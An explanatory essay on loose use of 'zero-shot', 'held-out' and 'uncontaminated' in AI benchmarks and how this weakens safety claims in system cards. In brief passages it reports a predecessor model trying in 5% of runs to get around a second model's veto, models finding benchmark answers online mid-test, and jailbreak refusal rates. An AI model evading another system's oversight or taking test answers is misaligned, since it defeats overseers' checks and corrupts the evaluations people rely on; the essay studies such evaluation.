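# Loose use of "zero-shot", "held-out" and "uncontaminated" in AI evaluation, and what it does to safety claims

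## How a test score becomes a safety claim

AI evaluations test what artificial intelligence models can do and how they behave. Many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Developers publish the scores when they release a model and also use them to argue that the release is safe. Three terms often accompany the scores. "Zero-shot" means, roughly, that the model had no examples to work from, "held-out" that someone withheld the test material from something, and "uncontaminated" that the answers had not leaked to the model before the test. All three terms have several meanings, and authors seldom say which one they intend.

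A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards hold, or that it behaves as intended, offered as grounds for a decision, usually about whether to release the model and with what protections. Getting from a test score to such a claim takes several inferences, each of which depends on facts about how evaluators ran the test. Reports often use "zero-shot", "held-out" or "uncontaminated" instead of stating those facts.

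### Training data and test data

Developers build a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a very large body of text well, and then train it further on selected examples and tasks. All of this material is training data. Evaluators then measure the model with a set of questions, called test data. These questions must be kept out of the training data because a model can reproduce answers it was trained on, and its score then measures recall instead of the ability the evaluators wanted to measure.

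For decades, researchers got this separation with little extra effort. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that the designer of an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set, so everyone trained and tested on the same split. How the data was divided also determined what the score meant. If researchers divide a collection of news articles at random, the test measures how a model does on more of the same news; if they divide it by date, the test measures how it does on later news. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found that researchers were already worried about the choice of split, and about systems being fitted to the test items through repeated testing. The separation was therefore imperfect even then,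 but a reader could at least look up what each set contained.

Now that models are trained on text from across the web, developers choose their own training data and often keep it private, so the people who write the tests cannot inspect it. The tests themselves are often public. Zhang and colleagues use "train-test overlap" for the extent to which test data appear in the training data, and they describe three ways it comes about. Developers may scrape a website where someone has posted the test. Test writers may draw on public material such as Wikipedia, so that the underlying text is in the training data even if the questions are not. Or someone may run the test through a company's servers, and the company stores the questions and trains a later model on them.

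Overlap also undermines comparisons over time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that if a benchmark leaks into the training data of a system's second version, it is no longer a valid way to compare that version with the first, however well researchers had validated it before. One response is to return to secret test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

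### Prompts, shots and elicitation

A model's answer depends on the prompt, the text it receives, as well as on whether the test questions were in its training data. A prompt may include worked examples, each a sample question with its answer, which researchers call "shots". A prompt with no examples is zero-shot and one with a handful is few-shot, though "zero-shot" also has older meanings that concern training rather than the prompt.

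Even "few-shot" can describe a task with many examples. Developers publish a report with each major model, usually called a "system card" or "model card". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "few-shot" task about a human protein, in which the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations, or around two hundred examples, and has to predict the rest. OpenAI gives these figures, so the full description won't mislead anyone who reads it, but a reader who saw only the term in a summary table would probably picture five examples.

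Worked examples are one part of elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. The most detailed recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends dividing test items into three groups with no overlap: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but the Network counts tuning on the reported items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

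Test items need to be kept out of both training and prompt selection, and different people are responsible for each. Even if a developer kept every test item out of training, an evaluator may have chosen the prompt by trying fifty on those same items. The term "held-out" could refer to either separation.

Other settings also affect the score. Some evaluators count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and that score rises with the number of attempts. Scores also generally rise with "reasoning effort", a setting for how much working a model does before it answers. A model with web access may find the benchmark's answers online. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to answer, which looks the same as inability if nobody reads the transcripts.

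### One score of 92%

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 92% "zero-shot on a held-out set" of 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 85%. The quoted phrase could describe at least three situations.

In one of them, the evaluators wrote the questions after the developer had finished collecting training data, kept them on their own machines, and gave the model each question once, without worked examples. The 92% is then a fair estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind, give or take about four percentage points for a sample of 200, and it puts the model above the threshold.

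Now suppose the developer held the questions out of only the last stage of training, and 120 of them were already on a public website, with answers, when it gathered its web text. The model gets all 120 of those right and 64 of the other 80. Its total is still 184, but its score on the questions whose answers it could not have memorised is 80%, which is below the threshold.

The questions may instead have been new, but the evaluators let the model try each one five times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. If the attempts are independent and the questions equally hard, 92% over five attempts corresponds to only about 40% on a single attempt, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. Whether such a model crosses the threshold depends on who uses it. Someone who can easily check the answers can get a success rate close to 92% by trying repeatedly, while someone who has to act on the first answer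 gets about 40%.

In each of these situations, the prompt contained no worked examples and someone withheld the questions from something, so the developer has not lied.

### From the score to the claim

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's biological abilities illustrates each step from test score to safety claim. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI tests for this indirectly, using proxies. In one of them, the model has to predict how well variants of the AAV capsid, a virus shell that gene therapists use as a delivery vehicle, will package. The model receives 5,000 sequences with measured values and then ranks 1,100 "held-out" ones.

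Astra's rank correlation with the true values was 0.528, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. A simple baseline scored 0.288. OpenAI had used expert advice to set an indicative threshold of 0.600, which it describes as preliminary. Astra also fell short of the thresholds on three other proxies. OpenAI concluded from these four results that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical and should keep the safeguards for High, the level below.

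The argument moves from a correlation to a shortfall on one test, then to a shortfall on four, then to the absence of an ability, and finally to a decision about safeguards. "Held-out" supports the first step. It means that the 1,100 values were not among the 5,000 that the model received. They could still have been published, which matters because the model had web search during the test. A leak would do little damage to this argument, though, because leaks push scores up and OpenAI is arguing from a low score.

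Elicitation is the weaker step in the argument. OpenAI writes that its evaluations give a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might draw out more. But a lower bound of 0.528 does not show that the true figure is below 0.600. Readers can conclude that only if they also believe OpenAI's testers were skilled and thorough enough to come close to the model's best performance, which no score can show.

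When the claim is that a model *has* an ability, contamination is the main worry. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, because of "contamination concerns". Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

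Developers also grade their conclusions, and the grade affects what happens next. Before these tests, OpenAI had written only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra's cyber abilities; afterwards, it wrote that the model meets that level. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour to "low rather than very low". Companies may also act on a risk they cannot rule out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not exclude that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

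Test scores also become claims that a safeguard holds. On OpenAI's set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the 91.5% depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind, and how they sampled the prompts. Changing any of these four changes the score, even if the model stays the same.

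Kaur says such a number can predict behaviour after release only if there are enough trials, the test prompts resemble real use, and the robustness extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. "Held-out" concerns the third condition. In a separate set of jailbreak tests in the system card, half the prompts came from a "held-out attacker", an automated attacker whose output OpenAI had not used as training data. If Astra resists that attacker, it has probably learned something more general than how to refuse the attacks it trained on.

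Kaur compares a risky model, which produces harmful output at some rate *p*, with an acceptable one that does so at half the rate. If neither hypothesis is already settled and a test of 520 prompts yields no harmful output, the likelihood ratio between them is [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]⁵²⁰. With *p* at 1%, this is about 0.07, so the clean result cuts the odds on the risky hypothesis roughly fourteenfold. With *p* at 0.1%, it is 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's mind. A clean score on this test is therefore good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones, even if the test is described as zero-shot, held-out or uncontaminated.

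### Ambiguous, false or missing

People who complain about loose wording tend to confuse three faults that need different remedies. A term can be ambiguous, it can be false, or the report can omit a condition the reader needs.

Ambiguity is the easiest problem to fix. The Astra card uses "held-out" both for measurements that the model did not receive within a task and for an attacker that played no part in producing training data. Both uses are correct. OpenAI clarifies the second by stating in one clause what the attacker was kept out of, and authors could nearly always do the same.

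False claims are harder to fix, because a better definition doesn't help. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI claimed in 2023 that there was no contamination in GPT-4's results on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. Someone then found that the model solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. A drop from 100% to zero is hard to explain by the small sample or by the possibility that the newer problems were harder. Everyone understood what "no contamination" meant, but the claim still needed to be checked by someone with access to the training data or with fresh questions.

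Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as intended, to clarify which tests it had constructed after training. One of these tests measures whether a model tries to get around a second model's veto. Astra never tried, while its predecessor tried in 5% of runs. Readers needed to know when the test was built because a zero on a test that did not exist during training is better evidence than a zero on one that might have shaped the training. OpenAI also added a warning that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

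OpenAI calls one set of biology questions "uncontaminated" because, it says, it wrote them with a partner and never published them. That addresses scraping but leaves open whether records of earlier models answering the same questions were used in later training. The gap could be described as either a vague term or a missing fact.

Standards bodies have begun to work on both. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked the public which terms the field should define or standardise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says authors should state the intended interpretation, the test procedure and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. Requests like these amount to a reporting checklist, a list of what authors must state about how they did a study.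 Medical journals adopted such checklists decades ago in response to much the same complaint.

Whether AI needs checklists depends on two questions that evidence can answer. The first is how much, if at all, loose wording changes what a careful reader would conclude about a model's abilities and safety. The second is whether researchers who adopted checklists went on to report results that were more complete, more accurate or easier to compare.

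## What "zero-shot" has meant and what it leaves open

Researchers have used "zero-shot" to describe the absence of several different things. In the earliest work, it meant that a model's training data contained no examples of the category it had to recognise. Later researchers used it to mean that the model had not trained on the task, or that the prompt contained no worked examples. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so the word alone is little evidence of how new a test was to the model.

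### Unseen classes

The idea of zero-shot learning is slightly older than the term. In *Generalization to a zero-data task* (2007), Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio proposed handling a task that has no training data by giving the model a description of it, along with data from related tasks. The model learns from the related tasks how descriptions relate to answers, then applies this to the new description. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (2008), the same researchers tried the idea on character recognition and on a ranking problem in drug discovery. They also imagined an agent that could read a problem's specification before attempting it, which is roughly how people use prompts now.

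*Automating SBOM Generation with Zero-Shot Semantic Similarity* (2024) attributes the formal version of zero-shot learning to Palatucci and colleagues, who wanted to predict words from brain scans. They could not scan people for every word in English, so the model had to name words for which it had no training scans. It estimated properties of the word from the scan, then searched a knowledge base for the word that best matched them.

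In this sense, none of the training data may contain labelled examples of the test class. The model does need a description of the class, because the method cannot work without one. Some authors still use this definition. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), a review, defines "zero-shot" as making predictions about unseen classes.

### Unseen tasks and prompts without examples

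Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, say the meaning of "zero-shot" changed in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a series of models that match images with text. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 11.5% to 76.2%.

CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. To sort photographs into classes, a tester writes one or more prompts for each class, such as "photo of a cat", and picks the class whose prompts match the image best on average:

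ŷ(x) = argmax over y of (1/m) Σₖ ⟨α(x), β(zₖʸ)⟩

Here α(x) is the list of numbers for image x, β(zₖʸ) is the list for the k-th of m prompts for class y, and the angle brackets denote how similar the two lists are.

"Zero-shot" here means that nobody trained a classifier on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The classes are not new to CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images that must have included many pictures of cats, for example. Mehta and Harchaoui describe the change in meaning as a move from unseen classes to unseen tasks. They use "zero-shot prediction" to distinguish the newer sense from the older "zero-shot learning".

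With language models, "zero-shot" came to mean that the prompt contains no worked examples. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, credits the 2020 paper on GPT-3 with showing that a large enough language model can classify text from a prompt, without training for that task. Zero-shot in this sense does not require worked examples to be absent from the training data.

Developers then began training models to follow instructions across many tasks, as in FLAN, a 2022 method that Aarab also describes. For these models, a task is unseen if it wasn't among the instruction tasks used in training. Whether a task meets that definition depends on how tasks are distinguished. If a model has trained on judging film reviews, it isn't obvious that judging restaurant reviews is a new task.

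*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) splits the term "zero-shot" in two. It uses "zero-shot generalization" for a model that has to check facts using proofs in natural logic, a formal way of reasoning about sentences, without having seen such proofs before. It uses "zero-shot transfer" for a model that has trained on such proofs and then checks facts from a different dataset, so that only the dataset is new.

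| Sense of "zero-shot" | What must be absent | From where | What may still be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen class | Labelled examples of the class | All training data | A description of the class, and examples of similar classes |
| Unseen task | The task | The collection of training tasks | Very similar tasks, and the test text itself in earlier training data |
| Transfer without fine-tuning | Labelled examples from the test dataset | Any training done for this test | The classes, and perhaps the test images, in earlier training data |
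| Prompt without examples | Worked examples | The prompt | Anything at all in the training data |

The last row misleads most often. If a tester asks a language model whether a film review is positive and gives it no examples, the test is zero-shot in the prompt sense, even if the model trained on that same review with its label attached. If another tester invents a puzzle and shows the model five solved cases before asking it to solve a sixth, the test is few-shot, even though the task is far newer to the model than the film review was.

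Nobody appears to have counted how often papers use each sense, and some papers use two. *A Zero-Shot Classification Approach for a Word-Guessing Challenge* (2022) defines the term as applying a language model without further training, then adds that the traditional aim is to classify unseen classes. Aarab introduces zero-shot classification as predicting labels that the model did not explicitly observe in training, but a footnote gives a different definition, which requires only that the benchmark's own labelled examples be absent from training. Several of the benchmark's datasets involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, and those labels almost certainly appeared in the training data of any modern language model.

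*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) objects to how "zero-shot" is commonly used in both vision and language research. It points out that vision researchers train a model on a task with labels and call it "zero-shot" when they test it on the same task with a new benchmark. Language models train on so much text that many of their "zero-shot" tasks fall within what they have already seen, so it is unclear what counts as zero-shot.

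### "Unseen" classes that the model had seen

Even researchers who used "zero-shot" in its strict, original sense often failed to meet that standard. Around 2017, they usually built zero-shot image classifiers by extracting features with a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They split their own dataset into separate training and test classes, but some of the test classes were also in ImageNet, so the network had already trained on labelled pictures of them.

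*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a large comparison of methods, lists "unseen" classes that were also in ImageNet. In the aPY dataset, 7 of the 12 unseen classes were in ImageNet, including monkey, wolf and zebra. In the animal dataset AWA1, 6 of 10 were, including chimpanzee and giant panda. The overlap was much smaller in SUN (6 of 72 classes) and CUB (1 of 50). The claim that the classes were unseen was therefore badly wrong for two datasets and nearly right for the other two, and a reader could not have told which from the word "zero-shot".

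The comparison proposed new divisions whose test classes included none from ImageNet. According to *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), every method scored markedly lower on them. Some of that drop could have come from the new test classes being harder, rather than from removing the overlap with ImageNet. The same paper reports 88.5% on SUN with ten random divisions of the older kind, and calls these results "inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning". *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) treats such overlap as a violation of the zero-shot rule.

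Matching class names misses some overlap between training and test classes. For models that recognise actions in video, *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) removed test classes that were too similar in meaning or appearance to the earlier training classes. Someone has to decide how similar is too similar, so "unseen" is still a matter of degree.

A zero-shot benchmark can also understate how well models perform. *On Zero-Shot Recognition of Generic Objects* (Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi, 2019) found that structural flaws in the standard ImageNet test had made models look considerably worse than they were. It also found a bias in the dataset that allowed a trivial solution.

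The overlap problem has returned with CLIP, on a larger scale. *Never Seen Before* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies image search in which the user supplies a picture and a sentence saying what should change. It argues that existing "zero-shot" benchmarks for this task inflate scores by reusing public image collections on which CLIP was trained. Its replacement benchmark takes images from videos published after 31 March 2022, the release date of what it describes as CLIP's most recent training dataset. This works for models trained on older data, but stops working once developers train on newer videos.

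Yang and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the method has no training samples for the task, and also that the model has never seen the test images. Neither is the original sense, which is that the model has never seen the classes being tested. For example, a photograph of a cat can be new to a model that has already trained on many other photographs of cats.

### Choosing the prompt with labelled data

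A tester who puts no examples in the prompt still has to choose its wording. If the tester tries several wordings on labelled data and keeps the one that scores best, the labels have influenced the result even though none of them appear in the prompt.

*Jolia* (Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording matters for models that read CT scans. Much like CLIP, these models compare the scan with two sentences for each medical finding, one asserting it and one denying it. The researchers wrote eight pairs of templates, such as "[finding] present" with "[finding] not present", and "a CT showing [finding]" with "a CT without [finding]".

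They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one scan is drawn at random from the patients who have the finding and another from those who do not, AUROC is the probability that the model gives the first scan the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gets 100%.

For the most sensitive models, the gap between the best and worst templates reached 24 points. That is the difference between ordering 75 of 100 such pairs correctly and ordering 51 correctly, which is close to chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly chosen cut-off cannot explain the gap. Jolia, the researchers' own model, varied by at most 4 points.

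Choosing one template out of eight takes very little information from the labels, at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). Even so, a developer could truthfully say that the model never trained on a labelled scan when much of its score depended on using labelled scans to choose the template.

Khlaut and colleagues consider it unfair to report the score from the best template. Some models do well with a particular phrase because their training text contained it, so picking that phrase rewards a coincidence. They average over all eight templates instead, and find that the result settles after four or five. I think the best score is still useful if the report gives the phrase and mentions the search, because a hospital can then use that phrase without any labelled scans of its own. People who write their own prompts should expect a score closer to that of a typical template than to that of the best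 one.

In the same study, Khlaut and colleagues also describe a second procedure, which they call "long" zero-shot classification. It replaces the written templates with 100 real, labelled radiology reports for each finding, 50 from patients with the finding and 50 from patients without it, and averages each group. They describe the procedure in full, but a reader who saw only the name would not guess that it uses labelled reports.

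On one set of abdominal scans, the choice of procedure changed which model scored higher. Jolia beat another model, Merlin, by 78.0 to 77.7 with the short templates, but Merlin won by 84.3 to 83.0 with the reports. A third model, SPECTRE, rose from 64.2 with the templates to 79.7 with the reports. Two developers could therefore each publish an accurate "zero-shot AUROC" from the same scans and disagree about which model was better.

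These figures come from CT models, and the size of the gap may be quite different for chatbots, but the underlying problem is general. Mehta and Harchaoui split the error of a zero-shot predictor into three parts. "Prompt bias" reflects how poorly the prompts fit the training and test data, "residual dependence" is the error introduced by using text as a go-between, and estimation error comes from having limited training examples and prompts. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the estimation error, so a larger training set does not by itself correct for a badly chosen prompt.

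Testers can tune the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another, as the International Network's guidance recommends, so that the search doesn't inflate the score. The score is then fair for that prompt, but it still depends on labelled data, which a reader may take "zero-shot" to rule out.

### Definitions, disclaimers and replacements in 2026

Some researchers now say outright that others misuse "zero-shot". In *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues (2026) study models of graphs, which are networks of linked items such as accounts and payments. Following Eremeev and colleagues (2025), they write that existing "zero-shot" tests on individual items use labelled data from the graph on which the model trained, and that this "essentially violates the definition of zero-shot prediction". They report zero-shot scores only for predicting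 links between items.

Their own test shows how hard it is to use the term precisely. The model was originally trained to predict links, so the test used new graphs but a familiar kind of task. The results also depend on how much of the surrounding graph the model receives. On one task it scored 73.1 out of 100 with one step of the graph, 53.2 with two and 73.8 with three. The researchers say that it beat every baseline on that task by 10.08 points, which is true of the highest score. The two-step score is about ten points below the best baseline. They publish all three scores, but a user with no labelled data would not know which setting to pick.

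McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, replace "zero-shot" with "any-task inference". They use the new term for a model that can take any input and any task within some domain and return a prediction without further training. They prefer it because they care about what a user can do with a model, whereas "zero-shot" emphasizes how the model was trained. The new term implies nothing about the model's training data, or even its accuracy. It also covers models that receive labelled examples as part of their input, which many people would call few-shot.

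McDermott and colleagues argue that the two terms nearly coincide when tasks vary continuously, because the chance of meeting exactly the same task twice is then zero. This is correct but not very reassuring. Predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days is technically a different task from predicting it within 30.1 days, but a model trained on one has in effect trained on the other. When the list of possible tasks is finite, they note, a model could memorise all of them.

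Aarab keeps the term "zero-shot" but acknowledges in a footnote that the benchmark's 22 public datasets may appear in the training data of some of the models. Aarab checked the public documentation and avoided models whose developers list the datasets as training targets. This removes the known cases but, as Aarab acknowledges, not the undocumented ones. It also means that developers who document their data well are more likely to have a model excluded.

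*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) makes the best case for keeping the word. The paper tests whether programs that generate pictures can also analyse them, for instance by painting a requested object white and everything else black. It uses "zero-shot" in what it calls an operational sense, meaning that the tester gives the model only a text prompt and does not fine-tune, adapt or alter it for the task. It states that the model may still have seen related examples in training, which outsiders cannot verify for proprietary models. It therefore limits its claims to what the models do under this fixed procedure, and it flags any model with a known overlap in its training data.

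I think this defence succeeds for the claims they make. Anyone can check whether a tester followed the procedure, and a customer deciding whether to use a model as it comes may not care where its abilities came from. But the defence would not support a claim that the model can handle tasks unlike any in its training. Di and colleagues offer separate evidence for that claim. They tested the models on manga and paintings, for which training data with outlined objects should be rare. On manga, the generator Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct region, and the best specialist system scored 18.0. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain so large a gap, though this argument relies on a guess about what the training data contained.

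The definition also does not mention how the researchers chose a rule for converting the generators' grey images to black and white. They compared four rules and adopted the one that worked best across the same six benchmarks they report results on. The effect is probably small, because there were only four options and they used one rule for all the generators. But any benefit went to the generators, since the specialist systems did not need such a rule.

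## What "held-out" and "uncontaminated" rule out

Calling a test "held-out" leaves open who or what the test material was withheld from, and whether whole questions or only their answers were withheld. "Uncontaminated" is a broader claim that no information about the answers reached the model except through the ability being tested. An evaluator can make a test held-out by restricting access to the test file, but whether the score is uncontaminated also depends on everything in the training data and everything the model could reach during the test.

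### Held out from what

Authors often use "held-out" to mean held out from training, without saying which stage of training. Zhang and colleagues point out that models go through several stages, including pretraining on web text, fine-tuning and safety training, and that even a developer's internal records may not show exactly what data went into each. In the example of the 92% score, the developer had held the questions out of only the last stage.

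A set can also be held out from tuning and model selection. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and picks the one that scores highest on a 200-question test. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average, even though no version trained on any test item. Real versions share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a test set used to choose a version is no longer held out from development.

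"Held out from the developer" is a stronger claim than "held out from the public", because a developer can't train on items it has never had or use them to select a model. Keeping items from the public stops web scraping, but the developer may have written the items itself, in which case it can still do both.

Sometimes the organisers of a test publish the questions and withhold only the answers. Other people or models can then work out the answers and post them. Anthropic found model-generated answers to problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5. The AIME answers had not been withheld, and the official solutions were in the data too, but the case shows that unofficial answers can also end up in training data.

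Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses "held-out" even more loosely. It describes questions that Anthropic staff had rewritten from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, as "held-out variants". The rewritten questions were new, but the charts came from papers that are widely available online.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Anyone can download a public test set, usually with its answers. The owner of a semi-private set keeps it off the web but sends the questions to developers' servers to test their models, as with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The owner of a private set never lets the questions out of its control.

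| Kind of set | Who may have the items | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The model can produce these answers, and outsiders can inspect the items and repeat the test | Whether the model had seen the answers |
| Semi-private | The owner, and any developer whose model has taken the test | The model did well without copying the items from the web | Whether a developer stored the items and trained on them |
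| Private | The owner alone | The model did well without having trained on the items | Whether the subject matter was familiar, and whether the items are any good |

A private set becomes semi-private the first time its owner tests a model through the developer's servers, unless an agreement prevents the developer from storing the questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an estimate by Balloccu and others that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

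Keeping the items secret also means, as Zhang and colleagues note, that everyone else has to rely on one organisation's judgement that the test is valid, unless it shares the set with a trusted third party. Outsiders can't tell whether a private set has errors in its answer key.

### Five routes to the answer

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination. In the first four, the information arrives through training. It can be the test item itself (direct), the material behind the item (derivative), the later event that settled the answer (temporal) or the general pattern of such items (distributional). In the fifth type, acquired contamination, the information arrives during the test run. The types are ordered so that the usual remedy for each one does not remove the next.

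In direct contamination, the training data contain the test item. Web scraping is the usual cause. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, a 2026 position paper, describes how quickly copies of a new benchmark spread through repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to exclude from later training data. Angulo and colleagues count paraphrases, translations and reformatted copies as direct, since none of them would exist if the benchmark's makers had kept it private. Holding the items out therefore prevents direct contamination, and developers can also search their data for items that have already leaked.

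Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the documents used to write the test items. Suppose researchers use published case reports to write a secret benchmark in clinical genomics. Even if no question leaks, a model trained on those reports can recall which genes they link to which symptoms instead of working it out. Holding out the questions doesn't prevent this, because the reports were already public. The problem is widespread in fields such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, where test writers rely on public documents to establish the right answer. They can reduce it by tracking each item's sources and by writing questions whose answers no single document states.

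Tracking sources covers the documents that a question's writers used, but the answer may also appear in later documents, a problem called temporal contamination. For example, a test might ask which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence available in 2015. If researchers identified the gene in 2018 and the training data run to 2025, the model can reproduce the discovery from its training data, even though every source behind the question predates 2018. Forecasting tests have the same weakness. Test writers can avoid it by asking only about matters that were still unresolved when the developer stopped collecting training data.

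A question about something new can still follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues use "distributional contamination" to describe a pattern so common in the training data that the model bypasses the intended reasoning. In their example, models that score well on newly written mathematical word problems often fail when a tester renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. To check for this, testers should choose a set of such changes before scoring, then report results with intervals for both the original and the altered items. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof. Publishing the procedure that generates the items also helps, because others can then make new ones.

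None of these remedies protects a test if the model can get the answers while taking it, as models sometimes do, from the web or from material in the test environment. Using new questions doesn't prevent this, since a question written in the morning may be online by the evening. Evaluators can cut off network access, remove answers from the environment and read the transcripts afterwards.

When a test includes web search, evaluators have to be more selective about what they block. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had a second model review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Acquired contamination depends on what one model does in one run, so only the people who ran the test can rule it out, and a benchmark's makers cannot do it for them.

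### Does a private set close only one route?

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Part of this is true by definition, because they classify a case as direct if holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure, and as derivative if it would not. The informative part is that other routes exist and that secrecy leaves them open, which the genomics example shows well enough.

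The claim is also slightly too strong. A model with web access can't look up the items with their answers if the items have never been online. Secrecy therefore also closes part of the acquired route, although the model may still find the items' source documents, or answers in the test environment.

The line between direct and derivative contamination is hard to draw for items that test makers copied whole from public material. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic left it out of the Mythos Preview card after finding a large fraction of its images in the training data, mostly through textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. This contamination is derivative because keeping MMMU-Pro secret would not have removed the textbooks from the training data, but it is also direct because the images are part of the test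 items.

The SWE-bench family of programming tests has the same ambiguity. Its problems come from open-source projects, where the reference answer may be the programmers' own published fix. In such cases, a model developer may be able to remedy direct contamination by filtering the item out of the training data, but nobody can hold the item out because the fix is already public.

Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that two of their boundaries are blurred. Acquired and direct contamination overlap when the published benchmark is itself the software environment that contains the answer. Distributional contamination closely resembles a failure of construct validity, in which the test does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. They separate the two by treating the training data as the cause of distributional contamination.

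It is doubtful whether this makes distributional effects contamination. Familiarity with a pattern is also what people ordinarily call learning. If a model has practised on ten thousand olympiad problems and solves a new one, it has earned the description "can solve olympiad problems". The same success is weaker evidence that it can reason through unfamiliar mathematics. The training data are identical in both cases, and only the claim has changed. (Angulo and colleagues accept that contamination is relative to the claim.)

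The cause is also hard to establish. If an irrelevant clause makes a model fail, the cause could be overfamiliar templates or a general weakness in reading, and an outsider without the training data can't tell which. Testing altered items exposes the failure either way. Angulo and colleagues also write that distributional contamination "leaves no inflation signal", which seems inconsistent with their own test for it, a gap between scores on original and altered items. It would be clearer to report the gap as a limit on what the test measures, and to use "uncontaminated" only to mean free of the other four types. For a related reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer "train-test overlap" to "contamination". They say that overlap is not always bad and that they ultimately care about how far a model generalises.

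### Searching the training data

Developers who write "we decontaminated" have usually searched their training data for text that resembles the test items and deleted what they found. How much contamination this removes depends on the matching rule. According to its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents containing five or more exact matches to a benchmark's question-answer pairs. For longer test items, it compared 20-grams, or sequences of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed any document with more than 40% overlap with an evaluation. It also removed documents containing either of two canary strings, markers that benchmark makers add so that developers can recognise test material.

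For that model, "we decontaminated" means that Anthropic deleted documents meeting any of those three conditions. The procedure targets direct contamination. It was not designed to find source documents, later outcomes or familiar patterns, and it doesn't affect what a model finds during a run.

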